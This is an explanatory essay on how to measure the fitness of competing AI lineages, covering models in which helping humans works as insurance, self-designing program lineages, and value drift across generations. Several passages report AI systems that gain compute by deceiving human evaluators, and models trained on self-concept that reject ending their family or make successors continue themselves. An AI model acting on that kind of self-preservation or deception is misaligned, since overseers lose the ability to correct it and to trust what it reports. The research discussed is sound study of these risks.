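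Energy is an attractive measure for AI because a model that holds a thousand conversations at once could count as one copy or a thousand, but its electricity use is the same either way. But the total energy supply isn't fixed, since people keep building power stations, so one lineage can use more without leaving less for another.

Energy doesn't give a single ranking even in Van Valen's own account, because some strategies capture the most energy in the short run and others are better at avoiding extinction. He concluded that no concept of fitness could be both general and precise. His general formula takes the energy a lineage can expect to control at each future time, multiplies it by a weight the user must choose, and adds up the results. He preferred weights that decline slowly over time.

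The choice of weights can reverse the result. Suppose one lineage controls 10 units of energy a year for ten years and then dies out, while another controls 1 unit a year forever. If the weight on each year's energy declines by 1% a year, the weighted totals are about 95 and 100, so the lasting lineage is ahead. If the weight declines by 2% a year, the totals are about 91 and 50, so the short-lived lineage is ahead.

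Masel (2014), in *Eco-evolutionary "fitness" in 3 dimensions*, splits fitness into three parts instead of seeking a single measure: how fast a type multiplies when there is open space, how many individuals a given territory can support, and how good a type is at winning contests for places. She keeps them separate because they have different units. The first is a rate, the second is a density, and the third has no units because it is measured relative to rivals. Winning contests matters much more when space is scarce than when it is plentiful.

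Surprisingly, thrift need not increase a type's share of the population. Suppose a territory can support 1,000 individuals of a wasteful type or 2,000 of a thrifty type, and the two are otherwise identical. If they start with equal numbers in a small population, they fill the territory with about 667 of each, and the wasteful type occupies twice as much territory as the thrifty type. The thrifty type gains no share because the space it saves is equally available to its rivals.

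Masel's result assumes that nobody can keep what they save. An AI developer that owns its chips can use the computing time it saves to run more of its own models, so efficiency would help its lineage grow. Efficiency wouldn't help in this way on a shared public computer, where spare time goes to whoever asks next. Whether competition favours an AI value system that avoids waste may therefore depend on property rights.

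In 2004, Lewontin and the philosopher André Ariew went further and argued against reducing fitness to one number. They distinguished how well an organism suits its surroundings, which was Darwin's concern, from the reproductive rates in population geneticists' equations. Even those rates aren't enough to predict which type will spread without knowing a good deal about its life history and population. For example, an early birth counts for more than a late one in a growing population, because the newborn makes up a larger fraction of the population it joins. The reverse is true in a shrinking population.

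### Five ways to count AI success

Counting copies seems the closest to counting organisms, but the available counts disagree. Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads for Qwen in the six months before Hugging Face published a much lower figure. It also claimed more than 300,000 models derived from Qwen, while Hugging Face counted 151,448. Even an agreed total would be hard to interpret, because one download can lead to thousands of running copies or to none, and copies of one model don't necessarily share the same values. The count also leaves out Google's flagship Gemini models, because nobody outside the company can download them.

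Compute is easier to compare, but owning it is different from using it. Epoch AI estimates that five large technology companies owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Yet most developers of the most advanced models don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so it began estimating use separately in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Use usually matters more in a contest between value systems because the running model's values steer the computation, but an owner who can end the lease may have final control over how the compute is used.

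Wealth is a useful measure because money can buy most of the other things, but the figures depend on accounting. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that when other companies sell access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic records everything the customer pays as revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of what customers paid for its models in this way, so the same spending added five times as much to Anthropic's reported revenue.

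Energy is useful mainly as a way to estimate compute. Epoch AI used the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres to estimate that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million chips. The conversion depends on chip efficiency, so a lineage whose chips do twice as much computation per watt gets twice the compute from the same power.

Influence over decisions is probably what most people worry about, and it is the hardest to count because it needn't be proportional to anything else. Suppose three AI lineages cast 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes on a board that decides by majority. Any two of them can outvote the third, so the smallest has as much voting power as either of the others. If its share rises to 30% and the others fall to 35% each, all three still have equal power. But if one lineage goes from 49% to 51%, it controls every decision.

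Two value systems can rank in opposite orders on two of these measures, even when every count is accurate. Suppose AIs with one value system, Reach, aim to help as many people as possible and run as many small copies. AIs with another, Depth, aim to solve the hardest problems and run as a few large copies. The two groups start with equal compute, and both grow over a year.

| | Start | One year later |
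|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1,000 copies using 1 unit each | 3,000 copies using 0.5 units each |
| Depth | 100 copies using 10 units each | 150 copies using 20 units each |
| Reach's share of copies | 91% | 95% |
| Reach's share of compute | 50% | 33% |

Reach is outcompeting Depth in copies but losing to it in compute. Reach may have more influence on elections if every copy advises the same number of voters, but Depth may have more influence on technology if scientific discoveries depend on large amounts of compute.

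### Exchanging one currency for another

The conflict between Reach and Depth matters less if they can turn one resource into another. Copying software is easy, so Depth could use its 3,000 units of compute to run 6,000 copies as small as Reach's, twice as many as Reach has. Reach's 1,500 units would run only 75 copies as large as Depth's. Depth could lead in both copies and compute whenever it chose to, so compute is the better guide to what each could do.

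Working markets extend this to wealth and energy. A lineage with money can buy chips and electricity, and one with spare chips can rent them out. Prices then serve as exchange rates, and a lineage's total wealth measures what it can get. But a change in prices can change which lineage is richer, even if neither gains any chips or money. If one lineage owns 100 chips and another has $120, the second is richer when a chip costs $1, and the first is richer when a chip costs $1.50.

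Some resources can't be exchanged for others. Suppose the law requires a licence for every running copy and Depth holds 150 licences. Depth then can't use its extra compute to run more than 150 copies. If regulators cap the compute each lineage may use, a lineage at the cap can keep getting richer but can't buy more compute. Most legal systems also forbid selling votes.

Force can also break the link between wealth and compute. A government that seizes a data centre gains compute without paying for it, and the previous owner's wealth can't prevent this unless it can buy protection. Where seizure is common, the ability to win a fight may be a better predictor than income of who holds compute.

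Contracts create smaller barriers. According to Epoch AI's documentation, a developer may earn money from compute that another company uses to sell the developer's models, but be unable to move that compute to research. The developer's income and the compute it can redirect can then grow at very different rates. Similarly, an open model can spread to millions of machines without giving its developer any claim on their computing power or on what their owners earn with it.

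Values can limit conversion. Depth may have the compute to run 6,000 small copies, but if it cares only about hard problems and small copies can't solve them, it has little reason to run them. The exception is if it is patient enough to run them now for resources it can use later.

### Counting whatever predicts future share

One reply is that nobody has to choose a currency in advance, because the right one is whatever best predicts future share. This works fairly well for the dispute between R0 and r, since both were meant to predict which type would eventually make up the population. In Smith and colleagues' approach, a modeller first specifies births, deaths and growth in a given environment, then calculates what happens to each lineage in the long run. Once the modeller knows how crowding acts, they can calculate whether R0, r or something else gives the right answer.

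But the calculation has to come first. Diekmann calls it "ostrich policy" to choose a fitness measure without saying how crowding works, because the choice assumes an answer anyway. Similarly, someone who tracks an AI value system's wealth because wealth has predicted growth in the past is assuming that money will continue to buy compute. If a government later rations compute by licence, licences may predict growth better than wealth does, despite wealth's past record.

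The reply also assumes that everyone agrees on what the future share is a share of. That agreement is unnecessary if one value system disappears completely, since it then has no copies, compute or money. While both survive, which one is winning still depends on what is counted. If the trends in the table continued for ten years, Reach would have 99.99% of the copies and Depth 99.9% of the compute. Each would have won almost completely by its own measure, and better forecasts would not show which had won overall.

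The right quantity to count depends on the reason for asking. If the question is whether AI systems will still leave humans in charge, the relevant measure is influence over decisions. Whether copies, compute or money best predicts that influence is then an empirical question.

McShea (2023) warns in *Evolutionary Success* that people often make the mistake of starting with one standard of success and slipping into another. His example is an argument that humans have succeeded because their population has grown, and that controlling population growth would be a further success. A forecaster would make the same mistake by showing that growth-seeking AI systems will gain compute and concluding that they will run the world, without showing that compute will give them that kind of influence.

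## Growth under risks that a whole lineage shares

People who agree on what to count can still name the wrong winner if they average growth in the wrong way. If a lineage's compute grows in most years and collapses in a few, its average growth can be high even though the lineage is almost certain to die out.

### Average growth and typical growth

In *On population growth in a randomly varying environment*, Lewontin and Cohen (1969) showed that a population's expected size can grow without limit while its chance of extinction approaches 100%. In *The Two Faces of Fitness*, Sober (2001) works through one of their examples. Each year, a population has a 90% chance of growing to 1.1 times its size and a 10% chance of shrinking to 0.3 times its size. The average factor is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 1.02, so the expected size rises by 2% a year.

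But growth factors multiply. In a typical decade, the population has nine good years and one bad one, which leaves it at 1.1⁹ × 0.3, or about 0.71 of its original size. The geometric mean of the yearly factors is the tenth root of that number, 0.966, so the population typically shrinks by 3.4% a year. After a century, its expected size is about seven times its starting size, but its typical size is about 3% of its starting size. If many such populations existed, nearly all would dwindle, and a few lucky ones would grow large enough to keep the average high.

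Suppose lineage A grows in this way, while lineage B starts at the same size and never changes. A's expected growth is 2% a year. But A is ahead after a century only if it has had seven or fewer bad years, which happens about a fifth of the time. After a thousand years, its chance of being ahead is about 0.2%.

A common approximation of the geometric mean is the ordinary average minus the variance divided by twice the average. Here it gives 0.992, a loss of less than 1% a year, when the actual loss is 3.4%. The approximation works well for small fluctuations but badly understates the damage from rare disasters.

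Expected share can mislead too. If A starts with 1% of all compute, its expected share a year later is 1.02%, so it seems to be gaining, but if it starts with 50%, its expected share falls to 49.5%. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, explains that variability hurts a common type more than a rare one, because a common type's good years also raise the average against which it competes. Even when A is rare, it loses ground to B in the long run, because the ratio of A's compute to B's typically falls by 3.4% a year at any share.

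### When copies fail separately

A's bad years do so much damage because they hit every copy at once. If each copy had its own good and bad years, about a tenth of a large lineage would do badly in any given year, and the lineage as a whole would grow by a factor close to 1.02 every year. Expected growth would then correctly predict the long-run outcome. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) derives the more general result that when risks are independent, selection favours whatever behaviour has the highest expected number of offspring.

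Many real cases lie between the two. Suppose A divides its compute equally between two sites whose bad years are independent, and rebalances at the end of each year. Its average growth factor is still 1.02, but its geometric mean rises from 0.966 to about 1.001, so A no longer shrinks. With ten sites, the geometric mean is about 1.017. Frank makes the general point that the effect of variability depends on how closely the fortunes of a type's members are correlated.

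Independent risks still matter slightly in small populations. Sober imagines two cows that always have two calves each and two that have either one calf or three, depending on a coin toss. The steady cows' expected share of the next generation is about 52% if each variable cow has a separate toss, and about 53% if one toss decides for both. In a large population, the steady cows would keep their advantage under a shared toss but lose almost all of it under separate tosses.

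In such cases, the arithmetic mean measures fitness just as well as the geometric mean if one averages log growth, which adds up over time, instead of the number of successors, which multiplies. The average logarithm of A's growth factor is 0.9 × ln 1.1 + 0.1 × ln 0.3, or about −0.035, and *e* to that power is again 0.966. These cases therefore don't show that the geometric mean should be the default measure of fitness, although some philosophers of biology concluded that they do. Log growth also suits lineages that add copies continuously and have no separate generations.

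Pence and Ramsey (2013), in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, build a general definition of fitness on this idea. They take the expected logarithm of the number of descendants at some future time, divide it by that time, and find the value the result approaches as the time increases. When variability is low, this gives the same ranking as the expected number of offspring. However, their definition assumes that crowding doesn't affect growth, so it wouldn't determine the winners of the earlier contests for scarce server places.

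### Mixed behaviour as insurance

In *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)*, Stearns (2000) traces the use of the geometric mean to a paper on risk by the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. One of Bernoulli's examples is a merchant shipping goods worth 10,000 rubles to St Petersburg when five ships in a hundred are lost. Insurance costs 800 rubles, although the expected loss is 500. By the geometric mean, the merchant should still buy it if the rest of his fortune is less than about 5,043 rubles. Bernoulli also advised dividing goods among several shipments.

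A lineage can protect itself in a similar way if its members don't all behave alike. In Brennan and Lo's example, animals nest either in a valley, where their offspring survive only if it is sunny, or on a plateau, where they survive only if it rains. All the animals face the same weather, and it is sunny three-quarters of the time. An animal that always chooses the valley has the best chance of raising young, but a lineage whose members all do so dies out the first time it rains. The lineage that grows fastest has three-quarters of its members in the valley and one-quarter on the plateau. They call this the growth-optimal type.

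The growth-optimal type can be far behind for a long time. In one simulation, the all-valley type happened to get 13 sunny generations in a row and grew from 10 animals to almost 16 million, then one rainy generation killed them all. The growth-optimal type, whose weather was drawn separately, had only about 31,000 members after 13 generations but 174 million after 25. Stearns warns that when disasters are rare, types that take the risk can stay ahead for hundreds or even thousands of generations.

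*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies the same reasoning to copies of an AI agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in the other 20%, and copies that make the wrong choice leave no successors. A copy that always chooses the task succeeds 80% of the time. If 80% of a lineage's copies choose the task and 20% follow the rule, copies succeed only 68% of the time on average, but this split gives the lineage its fastest long-run growth. With 90% of copies choosing the task, the growth rate would be about 4.4 percentage points lower per generation.

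These mixtures help a lineage grow because the wrong choice is fatal. If copies that chose wrongly still left half as many successors as those that chose correctly, a lineage would do best to put every copy on the task. Mixtures also don't help where only completing the task is ever rewarded, because any copies that follow the rule instead slow the lineage's growth.

### Helping humans as insurance

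Lo and Zhao's explanation of how helpful AI systems could spread relies on this kind of insurance. They define an AI instance as a fixed amount of compute that is enough to run one copy of a reference model. A larger model counts as several instances, so they measure growth by compute. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which they assume lasts between a few months and a year.

In each cycle, every instance either helps humans or spends all its resources on making more instances. Lo and Zhao call the fraction of a lineage's instances that help humans its "aligned share". A lineage could have a high aligned share and still hold very little of the world's compute.

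In a normal cycle, an instance that doesn't help leaves *m* successors. Helping uses up a fraction *c* of an instance's resources, so a helpful instance leaves *m*(1 − *c*). With probability *p*, however, a shock such as a flaw in shared software, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown hits every instance at once. Instances then leave successors only if someone restores them.

Humans try to restore the helpful instances, but they make mistakes. If their accuracy is *s*, they restore a fraction *s* of the helpful instances and 1 − *s* of the others. Each instance they restore leaves *H* successors. The lineage may also have its own means of recovery, such as automatic backups, which give every instance another *L* successors whether it helped or not.

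| | Average successors after a shock | Successors in a normal cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Instance that helps | *sH* + *L* | *m*(1 − *c*) |
| Instance that doesn't help | (1 − *s*)*H* + *L* | *m* |

Helping therefore works like Bernoulli's insurance: it costs something in every normal cycle and pays out after a shock. To find the aligned share that gives the fastest long-run growth, Lo and Zhao average log growth over shocks and normal cycles. As long as humans target helpful instances better than chance, the best share is

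*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*L*/*H*)/(2*s* − 1),

or the nearest possible value if this falls below 0 or above 1.

Lo and Zhao call the first term the hedge. It is the value of helping as insurance, which is higher when shocks are common and lower when helping takes more resources. The second term, leakage, measures how much the lineage gains from humans restoring unhelpful instances by mistake. The third, substitution, reflects that a lineage that can restore itself has less need to earn human help. Leakage and substitution are both subtracted, and both are divided by 2*s* − 1, the difference between a helpful instance's chance of restoration and an unhelpful one's. When this difference is smaller, helping protects the lineage less.

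Suppose shocks hit 2% of cycles and helping costs 10% of an instance's resources. The hedge is then 0.02/0.10, or 20%.

| Accuracy of human targeting | Self-restoration relative to human restoration (*L*/*H*) | Leakage | Substitution | Best aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 90% | 0 | 12.25% | 0 | about 8% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0 | 9.8% | about 10% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 12.25% | 12.25% | 0 |

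If the lineage cannot restore itself, the best aligned share falls to zero once targeting accuracy drops to about 85.5%. If targeting is perfect, the share falls to zero once the lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as humans can. A lineage can therefore stop gaining from helpfulness while it still depends on humans for most of its recovery.

Even in the most favourable row, the insurance can take a long time to give a lineage an advantage. A lineage that never helps dies in the first shock, but in each normal cycle it grows about 2% faster than one with an aligned share of 20%. A contest lasting 30 cycles has a 55% chance of no shock, in which case the unhelpful lineage finishes ahead.

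Steady rewards would make a larger difference. If humans also give extra resources in normal cycles to the instances they judge helpful, the reward can make up for everything an instance loses by helping. If those judgements are 90% accurate and helping uses 10% of an instance's normal output, a reward worth 12.5% of that output is enough for selection to favour helping all the time. This resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, with accurate targeting in place of relatedness. Under that rule, selection favours helping relatives if the benefit, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the loss to the helper.

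### Benefits that reach every lineage

Humans who prosper with AI help may build more data centres, but this doesn't by itself favour the lineages that helped them. Suppose one lineage gives up 10% of its growth factor to help, and the resulting prosperity raises every lineage's growth factor by 20%. The helpful lineage's growth factor is then 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times what it was, while an unhelpful rival's is 1.2 times what it was. Both grow faster than before, but the helpful lineage shrinks by a tenth relative to its rival in every cycle. After 22 cycles, its size relative to the rival has fallen to about a tenth of its starting value.

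The same reasoning explains why the best aligned share is zero when humans restore instances at random. Every lineage then gets the same protection, but only the helpful ones give anything up for it. Shared prosperity can still matter indirectly. If it lets humans restore more instances after a shock, and they can accurately identify the helpful lineages, a helpful lineage has more to gain from their choice.

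Growth in the AI population can have the opposite effect. Suppose humans can restore only a fixed total amount of compute, so each instance gets less as the population grows. If a lineage can initially restore itself 1% as well as humans can, a roughly twentyfold increase in the population is enough to reduce the optimal aligned share to zero, even with perfect targeting and no improvement in the lineage's own backups. The loss of helpfulness becomes permanent if AI can keep growing without human help. If it can't, shocks keep the population from growing without limit, and helpfulness may return.

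Lineages may also spend resources on better backups instead of helping. With perfect targeting and a 10% cost, each unit of output spent on helping yields 10*H* of restoration. If a unit spent on backups yields more, selection favours backups alone. The lineage still spends 2% of its output on protection, but humans no longer benefit from it.

Lo and Zhao also ask how much help humans would need. In their model, helpful activity increases human population growth and unhelpful activity reduces it. If the two effects are equally strong and AI's influence keeps growing without limit, humans need an aligned share of more than half, so 20% isn't enough. They tried 400,000 combinations of assumed parameter values in which humans gave no rewards in normal times and lineages couldn't restore themselves. Selection favoured enough help in 2.4% of them. Rewards worth 20% of normal output raised this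 to 36.4%. Lo and Zhao chose the ranges for illustration, and nobody has good estimates of how often such shocks occur, so these percentages aren't probabilities of human survival.

### Assumptions about behaviour and time

The model tracks what AI systems do, which is only a rough guide to what they value. An aligned share of 20% could come from a value system that puts human welfare first in a fifth of situations, or from one that helps people only in order to get repairs.

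The result also depends on instances deciding independently, so that a fifth of a lineage's instances can help while the rest don't. But copies of one model may well make similar choices in similar situations. Lo and Zhao work out the extreme case, in which all of a lineage's instances make the same choice in each cycle. Selection then favours either always helping or never helping. With the same shock probability and cost, and no self-restoration, it favours always helping only if human targeting is more than about 99.4% accurate, so at 90% accuracy it favours never helping.

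The best aligned share also depends on the length of a generation. Suppose developers replace a yearly cycle with two half-yearly ones, so the chance of a shock per cycle falls from 2% to about 1%. If helping still takes 10% of an instance's resources in every cycle, the lineage gives up those resources twice as often for the same protection, and the best aligned share falls from 20% to about 10%. If helping takes only 5% per cycle, the best share stays close to 20%. Figures for shock risk and the resources used for helping therefore mean little without the length of the cycle.

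Selection may also be too slow to reach the predicted share. With perfect targeting and no self-restoration, a lineage with the best share, 20%, outgrows one with a 50% share by only about 1.2% per cycle. If the 20% lineage starts at a hundredth of the other's size, it needs at least 380 cycles on average to catch up. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which the AI population began by helping much more than selection would sustain. The median time to come close to the predicted share ranged from 600 to 2,200 cycles.

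Successors would have to keep inheriting the same tendency to help over so many cycles, but lineages that redesign themselves might change it much sooner. A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), compares the speed of deliberate change with that of ordinary selection.

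## What "in the long run" means when AI systems design their successors

AI systems may redesign themselves many times before slow selection determines which value system wins. A long-run prediction therefore needs to specify a date and what would still count as the same competitor by then.

### Choosing a date

Abrams (2009), in *The Unity of Fitness*, argues that "fitter" has a definite meaning only over a specified interval of time. He defines type A as fitter than type B over an interval if A is more likely than B to have the larger proportional gain in share by the end. A can be fitter and still lose, because the definition concerns probabilities.

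Suppose lineage A grows by 10% per cycle but has a 2% chance each cycle of being banned by a government, which would permanently reduce its compute to zero. Lineage B grows by 5% and runs no such risk. A gains on B over any interval without a ban.

| Length of interval | Chance that A has gained on B | Fitter lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cycles | 82% | A |
| 34 cycles | 50.3% | A |
| 35 cycles | 49.3% | B |
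| 100 cycles | 13% | B |

A is fitter over 30 cycles, and B is fitter over 100. A's expected size is larger than B's at every date (1.10 × 0.98 = 1.078), but here too expected size does not reliably predict the likely winner.

Choosing a very long interval doesn't avoid the problem. One biologist proposed measuring fitness by the chance of lasting 100 million years, but if the whole population dies out sooner, every type scores zero. Expected time to extinction can also mislead, because a lineage with a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a trillion years has an expected lifetime of at least a million years, even if it will almost certainly be gone within a decade. Pence and Ramsey's measure follows log growth into the unlimited future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, it is zero if all of an organism's possible lines of descent eventually die out, and it may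 be undefined if their numbers fluctuate wildly.

Brandon objected to long-term measures in general because selection has no foresight. Abrams replied that short-term probabilities already imply the long-term ones. The chance that a population moves from one state to another in two generations is the sum, over every state it could be in after one generation, of the chance that it reaches that state and then moves to the final one. The same calculation works for AI systems that design their successors if the short-term probabilities include the chance of each possible design.

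Those chances are much harder to estimate than current growth. Even in yeast, *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates* found that short-term fitness largely but not entirely predicted long-term outcomes. Interactions between lineages may also affect outcomes, as may "evolvability", the ability to adapt in future. Evolvability probably matters more for AI systems that can redesign themselves completely.

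### A branching tree of programs

Harris builds a model for this case. Each program designs successors, which design successors of their own. No program ever appears twice, so the possible histories form a tree that keeps branching. Two quantities determine what happens:

- *Q*(*n*, *m*) is the probability that program *m* designs program *n*. It depends on how *m* works.
- *f*(*m*), the fitness of *m*, is the amount of compute that *m*'s successors receive for each unit *m* holds. In the model, humans set this.

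For example, suppose a program holds 10 units of compute, has a fitness of 1.2, and designs X three-quarters of the time and Y the rest of the time. X then receives 9 units and Y receives 3.

Small systems of roughly this kind already exist. In the *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a coding agent studies its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. This produces a new agent, which then takes the tests.

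In Harris's model, a trait is any property that a program either has or lacks, such as descent from a particular program or pursuit of a particular goal. Its share π(*t*) is the fraction of compute held by programs with the trait in generation *t*. He defines four long-run outcomes.

| Outcome | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over | π(*t*) → 1 | The share approaches 100% |
| Dies out | π(*t*) → 0 | The share approaches zero |
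| Survives | lim sup π(*t*) > 0 | The share keeps coming back to some substantial level |
| Prospers | lim inf π(*t*) > 0 | From some date on, the share never falls below a fixed floor |

The upper limit (lim sup) is the highest level that the share keeps approaching, however late one starts watching, and the lower limit (lim inf) is the lowest. A value system prospers if its share alternates forever between 40% and 60%. It survives without prospering if its share keeps returning to 90% but its lows in between approach zero.

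### The lineage exponent

Let *Z*(*t*) be the total compute that a program's descendants hold after *t* generations, starting from one unit. Each generation multiplies this total by the average fitness of the descendants alive at the time, weighted by how much compute each holds. The lineage exponent is the growth factor per generation that results in the long run:

*g* = lim *Z*(*t*)^(1/*t*) as *t* → ∞.

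It combines an arithmetic mean across the members of a lineage in each generation with a geometric mean across generations, the two kinds of average from the previous section. Harris's model has no random shocks, so growth changes only because the programs change.

A program's own fitness may be a poor guide to its exponent. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have 1.1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have 1.2. After one generation, A's line is three times as large as B's. B's line overtakes it in the fourteenth generation, and its lead keeps growing because its exponent is 1.2 and A's is 1.1.

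Developers of self-improving agents have run into the same problem. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues built in 2025 after noticing that an agent's benchmark score could be a poor guide to how much it could improve itself. Their system evaluates an agent by the combined performance of all its descendants.

Exponents are useful because the larger one wins. Divide all programs into two groups, S and T, with exponents *g*(S) > *g*(T), and choose two numbers *a* < *b* that both lie between the exponents. After enough generations, T's total is at most *a*ᵗ and S's total is at least *b*ᵗ. T's share is then at most

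*a*ᵗ / (*a*ᵗ + *b*ᵗ) = 1 / (1 + (*b*/*a*)ᵗ),

which approaches zero because *b*/*a* is greater than 1. So S takes over and T dies out. The proof gives no date. If the exponents are 1.100 and 1.101, S needs about 2,500 generations to go from a tenth of T's size to equality.

### Contests without a long-run winner

Sometimes a lineage has no exponent because its average growth factor never settles down. Harris gives the example of a single line of programs whose fitness alternates between 1 and 2 in blocks, each longer than all the earlier blocks combined. The blocks might last 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 generations, and so on. A rival with a constant fitness of 1.5 keeps losing the lead and regaining it.

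| End of generation | Average growth factor of the alternating line | Larger line, from an equal start |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | Rival |
| 20 | 1.74 | Alternating |
| 276 | 1.04 | Rival |
| 65,812 | 1.99 | Alternating |

If the pattern continues, each line repeatedly comes close to taking over. Both survive but neither prospers, so there is no long-run winner, although we can still say which line is ahead in a particular generation, such as generation 276. Harris can still compare such lines by their upper and lower exponents, the highest and lowest values that the average growth factor keeps approaching. Takeover is certain if one group's lower exponent exceeds the other's upper exponent.

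Equal exponents don't guarantee coexistence either. Suppose two lines start at the same size. One has a constant fitness of 1, and the other has a fitness of *t*/(*t* + 1) in generation *t*, which is ½, then ⅔, then ¾, and so on. The second line's fitness approaches the first's, so both exponents are 1. But by generation *t*, the second line has shrunk to 1/*t* of its starting size. Its share is then 1/(*t* + 1), which falls to 1% by generation 99 and keeps falling towards zero.

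### Why fitness need not rise

In biology, Fisher's fundamental theorem states that if offspring exactly resemble their parents, selection raises average fitness in every generation until no differences in fitness remain. AI systems that design their successors don't meet this condition, because a successor can differ from its designer. In the simplest counterexample, each program designs a single successor that is slightly less fit than itself. Selection can't stop the resulting decline because no program produces a fitter successor.

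A capable system may design worse successors because a temporary loss of fitness may be a step towards a better design, or because it may measure improvement wrongly. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* analyses lineages that generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. In the earlier example of a task and a rule, a lineage grew fastest when 80% of its copies chose the task. Suppose 70% do, but the lineage's own tests give 60% the highest score. As the lineage redesigns itself, its scores improve while its long-run growth rate falls from 2.6 percentage points below the best possible to 9.2 points below. Testing more variants only gets it to the wrong target sooner. Selection on actual results can eventually correct the population's behaviour, but perhaps slowly.

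Harris looks for conditions that would make fitness rise after all. Suppose every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. The long-run growth factor per generation then can't fall below η times *f*\*, the highest fitness that any program can approach. This is a weak guarantee. If η is 0.1 and *f*\* is 2, the lower bound is 0.2, so the population could still shrink by 80% each generation.

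A stricter condition, which Harris calls η-locking, is enough. Every program must have at least a chance η of designing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only ever produces more copies of itself. If *f*\* is finite, average fitness then converges to *f*\*. To see why, pick a level *a* slightly below *f*\* and compare two groups:

- Locked programs with fitness above *a* grow by more than *a* per generation and lose nothing to other designs.
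- All other programs together grow by at most *a*. This is obvious for those with fitness of *a* or less. The fitter ones lose at least a fraction η of their successors to the locked group, which leaves them growing by at most (1 − η)*f*\*, and this is below *a* if *a* is close enough to *f*\*.

By the takeover criterion, the locked group takes over. Since *a* can be as close to *f*\* as one likes, almost all compute ends up with programs of nearly the highest fitness. The argument fails if fitter and fitter programs keep appearing without limit, and unfit programs can then remain a large part of the population.

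Locked copies also keep their values, so under this condition selection can preserve a value system indefinitely. But the theorem doesn't determine which value system survives, because programs with quite different goals may be equally fit. It also assumes that a copy's fitness stays the same whatever its rivals do. A perfect copy of a ten-year-old trading agent would probably earn less against today's competitors than the original did when it was new.

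The result also depends on the criteria for allocating compute. If humans allocate it partly by their own judgement, a program may gain compute by deceiving them. Harris considers a case where fitness is the sum of genuine capability and successful deception, which evolve independently. Under η-locking, with fitness bounded, the population then approaches the maximum of both. He suggests that objective tests could reduce the selection for deceiving human evaluators, though programs might still exploit the tests.

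### When a lineage wins but its values lose

One lineage of AI systems can outgrow another even as almost none of it keeps its original values. Suppose lineages A and B start with equal compute, and A grows by 20% per generation while B grows by 10%. B always passes on its values, but in every generation a tenth of A's compute goes to successors with other goals. These successors grow as fast as the rest of A and never return to A's original goals.

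| Generation | A's lineage | A's original values | Other values within A's lineage | B's lineage and values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 70% | 25% | 46% | 30% |
| 25 | 90% | 6% | 83% | 10% |
| 50 | 98.7% | 0.5% | 98.2% | 1.3% |

A's lineage takes over, but the share of its compute that serves its original values shrinks toward zero. As in the first example of imperfect transmission, the compute serving those values grows more slowly than B's (1.20 × 0.90 = 1.08, against 1.10), so A's founders end up with less of what they wanted than B's founders do.

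The Price equation, which Harris uses to derive Fisher's theorem, divides the change in any average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to differences between parents and offspring. In the first generation, selection raises the share of A's original values from 50% to 52.2%, because their holders grow faster than average. Imperfect transmission then removes a tenth of that share, or 5.2 percentage points, leaving 47.0%.

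Unlike a lineage, which by definition grows only through its own members, a value system can also gain holders when a program that doesn't share it designs one that does. Harris points out that the growth of a trait therefore can't in general be calculated from the fitness of its current holders alone. A goal that many unrelated systems tend to arrive at could stay common even if each lineage soon abandoned it.

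A lineage can also succeed because of one small branch. An ancestor's exponent is always at least as high as any descendant's, since the ancestor's total includes the descendant's. In one of Harris's examples, a program of fitness 1 designs successors of fitness 1.5 and 0.5 with equal probability, and the changes halve in size at each later step. Descendants of the weaker successor can approach a fitness of 1 and descendants of the stronger one can approach 2, so the weaker branch dies out. If the stronger successor has different goals from the founder, the founder's lineage succeeds only through a branch that doesn't share the founder's goals.

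Whether an AI system would try to prevent this may depend on whether it identifies with its lineage or its goals. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open models on plain statements about what "I" refers to. Versions trained to identify with their model family became 27 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to end that family, but 17 to 35 points less likely to reject other changes, including replacing their goals or preferences. Versions trained to identify with their goal became 8 points more likely to reject replacing it.

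The models also chose how to configure a more capable successor that didn't yet have any goals. In 96% of cases, the original models chose to have it follow the human operator. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose to make it a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of cases. These were answers to hypothetical multiple-choice questions, and no model could act on them.

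Values can pass between models even when nobody intends it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that small models picked up a larger model's value preferences from its answers to ordinary tasks, even though the training data contained no explicit opinion questions.

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed such transmission for ten generations. They trained three copies of a model to prefer owls, had each one continue sequences of numbers, and discarded any output that contained words. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers and repeated the process. The first models mentioned owls every time when asked to choose an animal. The next generation did so 55.6% of the time and the tenth 21.1%.

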